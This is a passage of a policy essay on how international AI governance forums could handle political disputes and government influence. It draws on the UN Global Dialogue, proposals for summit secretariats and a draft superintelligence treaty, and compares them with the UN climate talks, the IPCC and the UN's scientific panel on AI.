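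In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* warned against two days of scripted national statements. The organisers partly followed this advice. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* began with the UN's scientific panel presenting its report, followed by government statements and then thematic sessions, some in parallel. The national statements still did not all fit into the first day, and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript, shows the chair resuming the list on the second afternoon.

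The agenda did not stop people from raising other subjects. None of its four clusters was about weapons, but Secretary-General António Guterres used his opening speech to call again for controls on autonomous weapons.

### What the summary contains, and who complained

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

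- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits, so countries need investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

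None of the four points is about testing, although one of the clusters was on safe and trustworthy AI. The list is closer to the governments' ranking in the consultations than to everyone else's. The fourth point may well be true, but UN bodies ran the secretariat and had reason to welcome it.

No government could block the summary, which is its strength. The United States did not have to decide whether to sign anything, and it sent an official from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. But the "convergence" in the summary is the judgement of two ambassadors, and no government has committed itself to it. A summary like this can keep rivals taking part, but it doesn't show whether they agree on anything difficult.

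Most of the organised complaints came from groups outside government. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the co-chairs but said they had few chances to engage directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented. They asked for help with visas, confirmation when someone is added to the speakers' list, two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a clearer account of what the co-chairs and co-facilitators do.

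These administrative matters determine who speaks. A secretariat can exclude an expert without anyone making a decision that others could challenge, for example by confirming the expert's place too late for them to get a visa.

The coalitions also wanted the summary itself to adopt a precautionary approach to AI, to name uses that governments should ban, such as social scoring that leads to harmful treatment, and to call for moves towards standard benchmarks. The four areas of convergence include none of these. Some governments would probably have objected to at least the first two, so the co-chairs may have avoided a dispute by leaving them out.

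Even the attendance figures differ between sources. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries, while the Global Network Initiative reports that the co-chairs cited 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. These sources may have been counting different things, but a forum that published test results would need a much better record.

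The Dialogue shows that co-chairs can hold a very large meeting without a fight over the final text. It is weak evidence that they could protect technical work, because the Dialogue ran no tests and produced no findings that a government might want to suppress.

### A core team and two tracks

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo just before the Paris summit, when they could already see the theme drifting. They propose a small core team that would stay from one summit to the next, joined by staff the host appoints. They also want to divide the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of the most advanced AI and might have 16 members, including the United States, China and the EU. Track 2 would be open to more countries and would cover AI in the public interest.

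A committee of Track 1 members would set that track's agenda under a multi-year roadmap, and the host would set Track 2's. Members would choose each host two years in advance, and the previous, current and next hosts would work together.

The roadmap is the best part of this plan because it would keep advanced AI on the programme by default, while letting a host add its own interests in Track 2. The core team could also remind a new host of what earlier hosts had promised. But hosts would keep final authority over what their own summit produces, so a host could accept the roadmap and then put its effort into something else.

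The plan also moves control of the agenda from one government to a committee that includes both the United States and China. If the committee decided by consensus, either country could hold up the roadmap. Velasco and colleagues themselves expect that a steering committee could struggle to reach consensus. Two tracks might not have won both British and American support for the Paris statement, either. Britain might have signed a narrower text with more on security, but the United States objected to excessive regulation of AI, which would have come up in Track 1 as well.

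They were wary of a fully independent secretariat. Such a body can resist pressure from powerful members, but its host organisation or country may gain influence over it. The choice of host can also deter a member from the start. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has experienced staff and already supports other AI work, but China is not a member.

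### Permanent seats for the strongest institutes

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a different plan for the Network. Countries with the most developed institutes, then Britain and the United States, would hold permanent positions in a small secretariat. One to three of the other eight members would join them in rotation. If each turn lasted a year, each of the eight would serve about once every three to eight years.

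The proposed secretariat was meant to help members cooperate without becoming a separate centre of power. In practice its staff would represent governments, so the two permanent members would gain a lasting advantage in setting the agenda. That might be acceptable among allies, who would get experienced staff in return. But the secretariat would also depend on the two governments' enthusiasm. A permanent seat does not oblige a government to take part, and the United States was not listed among the participants in the Network's 2025 exercise on agents.

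Adan and colleagues suggest funding the secretariat through voluntary contributions at first, and perhaps later through a formula based on factors such as the size of each member's economy. Joint funding would ease the burden on Britain, but such a formula would make the United States the largest single payer and could leave the Network as vulnerable to losing US funding as the ILO was. A cap on any one member's share would reduce that risk, but smaller members would then have to pay more or accept a smaller secretariat.

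Their plan keeps most disputes with China off the agenda by giving votes only to core members, which would not include China. China could be an associate member that takes part in some working groups, or individual Chinese institutions could attend as observers. This would allow some technical contact, especially in groups set up for a single project, which can end quietly if cooperation fails. But Chinese scientists would be working to an agenda set by other governments, and Beijing might reasonably ask why it should supply models or data on those terms.

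Adan and colleagues also suggest that the Network leave out the question of how much risk from AI is acceptable, which they think is more about values than evidence. This may do more to prevent disputes than the arrangement of seats, since the secretariat could point to the mandate when someone raised the subject. On structure, the members have since done roughly the opposite of what the paper proposed and chosen a single coordinator. This is close to an alternative the paper mentioned, a secretariat inside one institute.

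### A technical body that can act first

The boldest of the three proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council that would govern the treaty by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would handle the details, and any council member could veto that body's decisions.

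The draft treaty would restrict the training of AI models rather than set up joint testing, but it covers cases where experts need to act before rival governments can agree. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change that limit immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the council's approval.

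Suppose researchers find a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, and the head of the technical body cuts the limit to match. If either government withholds approval, the old limit returns after 30 days, no matter how dangerous the experts think that would be. The draft is also unclear about whether a government could use its general veto before the 30 days are up.

Scher and colleagues could have chosen the opposite default, in which an urgent change stays in force unless both governments reject it. WTO members accepted a similar default for legal rulings. This would make the technical body much stronger, but it would also let one official impose a lasting limit on two superpowers, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing to that.

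Governments could also put pressure on the technical body through appointments and funding. Its head would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Dismissal would apparently need both governments' agreement, which offers some protection if only one wants the head removed, but either could refuse to renew the appointment or accept a successor. The WTO's appeals body stopped working after one member blocked new appointments. Council members would also pay the regular budget. With only two members paying equal shares, either could withhold half the money.

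The temporary power might work better in a testing forum than in the treaty it was written for. It could let a secretariat add an urgent test to the programme, for instance when a developer releases a powerful open-weight model, and willing institutes could run it before the members next met. A government's veto ends a limit on training, but if the institutes had already run the test and exchanged their logs, they would still have their findings even if a later veto stopped further work or a joint report.

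## Does separate time for political disputes keep them out of technical sessions?

A secretariat can write the agenda, but in a consensus forum any delegation can refuse to adopt it. Setting aside time for the political dispute, such as a separate session or agenda item, is a way to get that delegation to cooperate.

Supporters of separate time for political disputes predict that a delegation guaranteed a hearing will have little reason to interrupt other sessions. Sceptics think the arrangement will only reward interruption. They expect that the dispute will gain a permanent place in the programme, its sponsors will be able to trade their silence for concessions elsewhere, and other delegations will learn that threatening the agenda works.

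Both predictions can come true in the same forum. Suppose a delegation values airing its grievance at 10 and would lose goodwill worth 6 by interrupting a technical session. Without a separate slot, it interrupts. Once it has had its own session, airing the grievance again may be worth only 3, so it stays quiet. But if the forum gives slots only to delegations that have held up a meeting, another delegation that values a slot at 8 will hold one up and accept the loss of 6. The forum could avoid this by promising every delegation a slot in advance, but it might then have to provide many of them.

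A slot also does little about a delegation that wants a concession more than a hearing.

### Two days lost in Bonn

The UN climate talks are the best-documented case. Their parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they adopt everything, including their agendas, by consensus. Two subsidiary bodies, one for scientific and technical advice and one for implementation, meet in Bonn each June to prepare decisions for the annual conference (COP).

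In June 2025 the Like-Minded Developing Countries, which include China, India and Saudi Arabia, proposed adding two subjects to the Bonn agendas. One was Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, which obliges developed countries to provide climate finance. The other was trade measures such as the EU's carbon border charge. The session opened on a Monday, but parties did not adopt the agendas until late on Tuesday, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–26 June 2025* (2025). Simon Stiell, the head of the climate secretariat, said parties had spent 30 hours negotiating them. In 2023, delegates did not agree on the agenda until the day before the session ended, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2025).

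Neither proposal became an agenda item in 2025. The chairs promised consultations on finance and a report in November, which might lead to an item later. Parties agreed to discuss trade under existing items, including the one on a "just transition" for people whose livelihoods depend on fossil fuels, and added a footnote to the agenda to say so. This put the trade dispute inside another negotiation instead of giving it separate time. By the closing session, trade unions were asking delegates not to let "proxy fights on other issues" derail the talks on just transition.

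Some expert work continued while the agenda was blocked. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 17 June 2025* (2025) describes climate scientists presenting their latest findings and ocean experts opening a two-day dialogue. A finance workshop drew so many people that it needed an overflow room. Parties had mandated these events at earlier meetings, so they could start without a new agenda. For an AI forum, the most useful fact about the episode may be that experts with an existing mandate could work before diplomats had settled where to take up the dispute.

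Once the negotiations began, finance came up in most of them anyway. Parties argued until the last day over whether indicators of progress on adaptation should measure financial support, and they reached no agreement on a technology programme. *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* described the fight over the agenda as having set the tone. That may be right, but nearly every climate policy costs money, so some of these arguments would have happened even after a smooth opening.

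### Consultations in place of agenda items

The sponsors had compromised only for Bonn. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *There is no planet B* reports that they still expected to address both subjects at COP30 in Belém that November. Other governments also proposed items, and by the opening day the Brazilian presidency had eight to deal with.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 November 2025* (2025) says that the sponsors of one of them withdrew it, and that health was placed under the existing items on adaptation. The presidency offered consultations on the special circumstances of Africa and on mountains, and promised to record the results in the meeting report. That left what Carbon Brief's *COP30* calls the "big four": finance, trade, the gap between national pledges and the 1.5°C goal, and the reports in which countries account for their progress. The presidency promised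 consultations on these too, which it opened to observers.

Parties adopted the agendas on the first day, and the presidency held a four-hour consultation that afternoon. Holding the consultation separately worked if the aim was to get the technical negotiations started.

But Bansard, Eni-ibukun and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary of the 2026 June Climate Meetings* that bundled consultations on these disputes eventually produced the "Mutirão" decision, the conference's main political text. Even with separate time for these disputes, several groups interrupted the adoption of decisions in the closing plenary with points of order and objections, especially over the programme on cutting emissions and the adaptation indicators.

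Separate time can also fail for logistical reasons. In Belém, the chairs of the subsidiary bodies reported on the finance consultations they had promised in June. China and Saudi Arabia, whose finance negotiators were not in the room, complained that nobody had told them when the report was coming. The chairs had to agree to report again later in the session.

### From a rejected proposal to a standing programme

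The finance and trade disputes started together in Bonn, and their sponsors used the same tactic for both. They have since fared differently.

| Meeting | Finance under Article 9.1 | Trade measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bonn, June 2025 | Chairs' consultations | Discussed under existing items, with a footnote |
| Belém, November 2025 | Presidency consultations, then a two-year work programme | Presidency consultations, then a process of dialogues |
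| Bonn, June 2026 | The work programme opens | First dialogue, on 13 June |
| Antalya, November 2026 | An agenda item for the work programme | No agenda item, but an invitation to suggest topics for the next dialogue |

The EU objected to the new finance item in Antalya. It argued that the Belém decision had not created one and that the programme should finish within its two years, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 adopts climate finance work programme*. India read the decision the opposite way. Parties had refused to put the subject on the agenda in June 2025. Seventeen months later it had its own agenda item, and the two sides were already arguing over whether that item would be permanent.

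Sceptics of separate time would call this a reward for holding up the Bonn talks. Developing countries could reply that the obligation is already in the Paris Agreement and that they were entitled to discuss it somewhere. The trade dispute also complicates the sceptics' case, because the countries that raised it blocked the same agenda and have won less.

The two disputes also came up in other negotiations, even though they had their own forums. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that during the June 2026 session, the EU and Britain said they could not accept any reference to Article 9.1 or unilateral trade measures in a draft text on support for the least developed countries. This time developed countries were trying to keep the disputes out, and the disagreement delayed a text that was mostly about something else.

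The June 2026 session started quickly but was not productive. Parties adopted their agendas on the first day, unlike in previous years, but on many items they could not agree even to forward a document to the next meeting. Negotiators on the emissions programme met on nine days and ended with nothing to forward. Bansard and colleagues also list climate research and observation among the most difficult subjects.

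Refusing a slot has drawbacks too. African governments wanted an agenda item on the promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035 but did not get one. In a letter of October 2026, they argued that no existing item covered the promise and that parties in Bonn had been unable to agree how or where to discuss it, according to Exame's *COP31 começa sem disputa de agenda, mas adia debates sobre financiamento climático* (2026) ("COP31 begins without an agenda fight but postpones climate finance debates").

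### When the political text failed

Separating political disputes from technical sessions had a better result at COP31 in Antalya, although the conference itself looked like a failure. The Turkish and Australian presidencies had drafted two overarching decisions, together called the Antalya Pact. Talks ran almost 50 hours past the scheduled close, but parties still could not agree on whether to repeat an earlier commitment to move away from fossil fuels, and neither decision passed. The EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected to a draft without the commitment, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

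Even so, countries agreed on 36 other agenda items, by the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These included new arrangements for the Adaptation Fund, a subject deadlocked for years, and further work on the adaptation indicators. The presidency had an interest in giving a large number, and many of the decisions were modest. But they still took effect when the pact failed because they were legally separate from it. An AI forum could separate its papers in the same way, so that a dispute over a ministers' declaration does not affect the test reports.

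The separation was incomplete. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) also lists several ordinary items that failed, including the emissions programme, the item closest to the fight over fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung were writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and they blame the EU for the collapse. Under the talks' draft rules, unfinished items normally go onto the next agenda automatically, so the emissions programme will return without anyone having to win a vote or an argument.

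### A territorial dispute inside a dataset

Setting aside time for political disputes works only if delegates can separate those disputes from the technical work. In Belém, a subsidiary body was about to take note of a routine report on countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Ukraine pointed out that Russia's submission included data from occupied Ukrainian territory and asked for a footnote citing UN resolutions on the occupation. The body postponed the report until June 2026. UNFCCC's *SBI 64 Agenda as adopted* (2026) shows that in June the body postponed the report again, until November.

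A special session on the war would not have solved this, because Ukraine objected to the numbers themselves. If Ukraine had let them pass, its silence might have looked like acceptance. A joint AI testing report could draw the same kind of objection if it listed Taiwan among the participating countries, or described an institute as the authority for territory another member claims. An AI safety forum would need to agree on wording for such cases before technical discussion began.

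### Permanent slots in UN bodies

Two UN bodies have gone further than the climate talks by giving a dispute a regular place on their agendas. In 2007, the UN Human Rights Council made the human rights situation in Palestine and other occupied Arab territories item 7 of its regular agenda. No other item names a particular conflict. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, criticised the choice, and the United States cited the Council's treatment of Israel when it left in 2018.

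The dispute has not stayed within item 7. The Council has also held special sessions on it, including one in May 2021 that set up an open-ended commission of inquiry. The United States and some of its allies have often declined to speak under item 7 while taking part in the rest of the agenda. This suggests one benefit of a separate item, since it lets a government boycott a single debate rather than the whole meeting. But the item itself became a grievance, as the sceptics would predict.

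The World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, has discussed health in the occupied Palestinian territory as a regular item for decades. It normally does so in the committee that deals mainly with administrative, financial and legal matters, while another committee takes most of the health programmes. On paper, this clearly separates the dispute from most technical work. The arrangement did not protect experts who worked on the dispute itself, such as the three doctors whose report the assembly declined to examine in 1976. It is harder to say whether it has protected work on malaria or vaccines, because nobody knows how those debates would have gone without it.

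### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence is weak. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of setting aside separate time for political disputes, for instance by comparing similar meetings with and without it, and no AI forum appears to formally require it. The UN's Global Dialogue came close by scheduling government statements apart from its thematic sessions, but it had no technical findings to protect.

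The climate talks allow a short before-and-after comparison. The Bonn meetings in 2023 and 2025 had long agenda fights. Brazil then moved the main disputes into consultations, and its meeting and the next two opened without a long fight. This is encouraging, but each meeting had its own presidency or chairs, and delegations may have been tired of losing days. In Antalya, the heads of delegation also met late the night before, which may have mattered as much as the offer of separate consultations.

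Separate time probably helps a meeting start, but there is little sign that it keeps a dispute out of the other sessions, at least when the dispute is about something as pervasive as money. The sceptics' fear that a slot will become permanent has better support, from item 7 and from the finance programme's progress towards an agenda item. Their claim that it encourages other delegations to obstruct meetings remains a reasonable guess.

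Some delegates in Bonn suggested limiting the number of slots by requiring each new agenda item to have the support of a minimum number of countries from at least two regions. Parties did not adopt the idea, partly because they feared that such reforms would take control of the process away from them. In a small AI forum, such a threshold could block agenda items from the one rival whose attendance the others most wanted.

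### Excluding, freezing or answering in writing

A founding text can exclude a subject altogether. The World Bank's articles forbid it to interfere in members' political affairs and tell it to consider only economic factors. The Arctic Council's founding declaration says the Council should not deal with military security, but seven of its eight members still suspended their participation after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. An exclusion gives the chair a rule to cite. Members then argue about whether a subject falls under the ban, and the ILO's members never settled that kind of question.

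The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 instead froze its main dispute. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim by joining or has to recognise another country's claim. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

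This removes one reason to object. Without Article IV, Argentina might have to protest against every British research station in territory it claims, in case its silence counted against it later. Because the article stops stations from affecting territorial claims, scientists can work without those protests. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty when they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. However, the treaty, and so the freeze, applies only south of 60 degrees latitude. That leaves out South Georgia, where Britain's proposed toothfish limits failed.

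Climate diplomats use weaker versions of the same idea. In Antalya the conference president, Murat Kurum, left trade off the agenda "without prejudice" to its coming up elsewhere, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported. The conference also kept old proposals from Russia and Papua New Guinea to amend the climate convention on the agenda but "held in abeyance", so nobody discussed them. UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026) lists another item with a footnote that the listing does not prejudge a dispute over who governs the body concerned. These phrases require governments to concede almost nothing. They work for a government that is worried about its legal position, but much less well for one that wants money by a certain date.

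Written statements and rights of reply limit a dispute without banning it. In the UN General Assembly, a delegation that objects to another's speech can normally reply twice on an item, for ten minutes and then for five, and usually has to wait until the end of the day. A technical forum could go further and accept only a written statement, which it would attach to the record with any written answer. The delegation could then show its own government that it had objected. But the other experts would not hear the complaint in the session, and a government that wanted them to may not accept a written statement as a substitute.

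### Chip export controls at a workshop on hacking tests

Suppose American and Chinese institutes belong to a testing forum that decides by consensus, and its next meeting is a two-day workshop on how to evaluate models' hacking ability. The Chinese delegation wants to discuss American export controls on advanced chips, as China did in talks between the two governments in 2024, but the Americans want to discuss only the tests.

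The Chinese delegation would have a technical argument as well as a political one, because an institute that is short of chips might be unable to check another institute's results properly. In the Network's second exercise, Britain ran ten attempts at each of 13,000 prompts, and an institute with too few chips might manage only one attempt at each.

| Arrangement | What happens to the objection | Who can still block the workshop |
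|---|---|---|
| No special rule | China proposes an agenda item on export controls, and the United States refuses it | Either, by refusing to adopt the agenda |
| Separate session | Diplomats discuss the controls in another room or at another time | Either, until they have agreed on both the session and the agenda |
| Exclusion by charter | The chair rules the subject out, and China replies that computing power is part of testing | Either, if the chair's rulings need consensus |
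| Freezing clause | China takes part on the written understanding that this does not mean it accepts the controls | Either, by refusing to adopt the agenda |
| Written statement | China files its objection and the United States files an answer | Either, by refusing to adopt the agenda |

The arrangements in the table make a government less inclined to use its veto, but none of them removes it. Separate time also adds an opportunity for obstruction, because the United States would have to agree to a session whose purpose was to criticise it. It might well refuse, much as the EU resisted an agenda item on finance. China could then refuse the agenda, leaving the forum with the problem that separate time was meant to solve.

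The events that went ahead in Bonn suggest a way around this. If the members had approved the workshop at their previous meeting, the engineers could compare their logs while diplomats continued to argue over a separate session.

A freezing clause would suit this dispute less well than it suited Antarctica. Both governments could probably agree to a sentence saying that participation does not mean accepting any export control. That would protect China's legal position but would not get the Chinese institute any chips. A full freeze like Antarctica's would also bar new controls while the forum existed, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept that in return for a workshop.

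If the members hold a separate session, they could reduce its drawbacks by opening it to any member that asks by a fixed date, so that no member has to hold up a meeting to get in. They could also let the session expire unless they renew it, and not require it to produce an agreed text. Without a text to negotiate, the session is less likely to take over the meeting as the consultations did in Belém.

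The chair would still have to decide what to do with the technical half of the Chinese argument, and should probably let the engineers discuss it. That half concerns how much a hacking score changes when an institute can run only one attempt instead of ten. This is an evaluation question, and institutes in smaller countries would like to know the answer too. The question of whether the United States should sell China the chips belongs in the political session.

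## Should governments approve what the experts write?

When engineers report how a shortage of chips affects a hacking score, the American and Chinese governments will both care about the wording. A forum can let governments approve the text, ask only for their comments, or publish without consulting them.

Of the three, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments the most control. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, lets them advise. The UN's scientific panel on AI works without them once they have appointed its members. All three review published research and run no tests of their own.

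| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Governments approve an outline | Governments at Bletchley asked for a report on advanced AI | The General Assembly passed a resolution |
| Choosing authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate, and elected scientists select | A chair appointed by Britain leads independent experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
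| Governments' role before publication | They comment in writing, then approve the summary line by line | Experts they have nominated comment | They can give the co-chairs their views up to twice a year |
| Last word | Governments on the summary, authors on the chapters | The chair and writers | The panel |
| Time for a full report | Five to seven years | About a year | A year |

### Line by line in the climate panel

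The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. Scientists first meet to draft a report's outline. Once governments approve it, nominations for authors open, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. Hundreds of unpaid authors then review the published research, write long chapters, and revise them after experts and governments comment.

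The IPCC's authors condense the chapters into a "summary for policymakers", the only part that most officials will read. Government delegates go through it sentence by sentence with the authors present, and a sentence passes when nobody objects. The summary has to stay consistent with the chapters, so the authors can resist a change that the evidence does not support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing individual sentences. If governments cannot agree on a scientific point in the summary, the IPCC's principles allow the text to set out the differing views, but deleting the sentence is often easier.

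In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts and found that summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17 to 53%. In the one summary they followed through every stage, most of the changes came before the final meeting, as authors responded to written comments, and mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. This is a better record than the phrase "line-by-line approval" suggests, but the text shrank where a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree.

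The best-known cuts came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved a summary on reducing emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described the meeting in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Delegates removed almost three-quarters of the text in his section, sometimes because only one or two countries objected to a sentence. Stavins suggested changing the document's title from "Summary for Policymakers" to "Summary by Policymakers". He did not blame the delegates, because their governments expected them to protect their countries' positions in the climate negotiations.

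At the same meeting, governments also removed figures that showed emissions for countries grouped by income. The figures remained available in the longer report, but the episode is still a warning for AI testing because governments cut the material that came closest to showing who was responsible.

Delegates can also intervene before the authors have written anything. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) ("Trump's move could do enormous damage to the global climate cause") reports a complaint by Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, about a February 2025 session in Hangzhou. She wrote that key terms in the working documents, including "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement", had been questioned, replaced or deleted. Outsiders are less likely to notice such changes than a cut from a finished summary, because there is no earlier chapter to compare them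 with.

### Three years of argument over a date

The IPCC's members have also held up their current assessment over when to publish its three main reports, without disputing any of the findings. The Paris Agreement's next "global stocktake", a review of whether countries are doing enough, ends at the 2028 climate conference, so reports published in 2029 would miss it.

In Hangzhou, most governments supported finishing the scientific review by August 2028 but could not persuade the others. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that people had expected the decision to take minutes. The governments let the authors start work without a final deadline, according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*.

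In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time to agree. The meeting ran past its closing time, small delegations had to leave, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended it with the timetable and budget unsettled. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as supporting a 2029 date for the reports on the effects of climate change and on cutting emissions. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) also names China as wanting a delay.

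Several of these governments sell oil or gas and have an obvious reason to keep new science out of the stocktake. But Kenya also wanted more time, and its representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, argued that a fast process would not be inclusive. Authors from poorer countries do their IPCC work unpaid, often on top of another job, and may struggle to publish their own research before the cut-off.

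Zambia suggested keeping the earlier date but avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. This offered a way to separate the two motives, because a government worried only about inclusion ought to find the proposal attractive. The meeting ended without agreement on this either.

The authors can keep writing during the deadlock, but governments have blocked a guarantee that the reports will arrive in time to affect a decision.

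### A chair with the last word

At Bletchley in 2023, Britain commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in 2025 and 2026.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the interim version was written. The writers drew on published research, some of it not peer reviewed because the field moves too fast. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts and could register dissent, but Bengio had full editorial control. Ireland's representative thought the general tone "excessively negative", and the report recorded this in a brief note.

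Under the IPCC's procedure, a delegate with that opinion could have held up sentence after sentence until the authors softened them. Here, a note recorded the delegate's disagreement and the text stayed as it was. Readers learned more than they do from most negotiated summaries, because they could see both what the writers thought and that one government's nominee disagreed.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) kept this arrangement. More than 100 experts contributed, and together they had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine nations, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to the advisory panel. A nomination gives a government an early look at the argument and a chance to correct it, but does not commit the government to any finding.

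The process was independent of the advisers but not fully neutral. Pouget and colleagues point out that Britain had set the procedures alone, that most of the countries involved were rich, and that the writers could not use classified or proprietary data. The report also covered only risks. Many governments care at least as much about the benefits of AI, so they have less reason to pay attention to it.

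### Forty members and a divided vote

The UN panel was supposed to reach those governments. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel.

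The UN General Assembly settled on a panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with at most two from any one country or employer and none from the UN's own staff. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and must keep doing so if appointed. The panel elects one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. It produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when it chooses. The resolution does not require governments to approve a report or provide for them to amend it.

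It also says almost nothing about how the members should settle disagreements. In the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of all member states writes the rules of procedure. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on such rules for the AI panel and instead adopted a vague resolution, which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the rules.

The Secretary-General chose his list from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Inquirer Plus. The General Assembly usually approves such appointments without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay).

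Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but alleged that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not object to one without withholding support from the rest.

If the appointments had needed consensus, the United States could have left the panel without members, as it did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Instead, two Americans serve on a panel that their government voted against, alongside two Chinese members and one Russian. Appointing people in a personal capacity helps scientists from rival countries keep working together, though it cannot make their governments heed the panel's findings.

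Governments can still influence the panel. They confined it to non-military AI, they can decide whether to renew it, and some of them pay for it. The military exclusion has already limited the science. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) treats chemical and biological misuse as outside the panel's mandate where it concerns the military domain.

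### Why the co-chairs make no recommendations

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations (2026) announced that a first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The members found that AI systems were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure them, and that most countries lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models. They also listed subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, such as the effect of AI on employment.

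Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. When reporters asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to check new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise its work. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) quotes his fear that recommendations would "pollute" the evidence. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts.

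In an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Bengio gives the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example of this distortion. The example does not quite support his argument. The IPCC also avoids prescribing policy, but its members still fight over the summary because a plain statement of whose emissions are growing has obvious implications. The UN panel differs from the IPCC mainly in not needing governments' approval. Its silence on policy may make its report easier for governments to tolerate, and Ressa said it was why the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". But if governments had needed to approve the report, that silence would not have prevented a line-by-line negotiation.

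Evidence is also hard to separate from advice. The panel's members call platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describe one based at the UN as a "promising option". Some readers will take that as a recommendation, and the panel's own secretariat is part of the UN.

The panel still faced pressure to compromise, even without governments. Ressa told reporters that getting 40 scientists to agree pulls a text towards the centre, and that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". The report's disclaimer describes a different standard, a "broad consensus" in which members need not endorse every point. If every member had to accept each sentence, the panel had something like the IPCC's rule, with scientists in place of governments. If not, readers need to know how many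 members could disagree with a finding before it was removed.

### Has the panel shown that it is independent?

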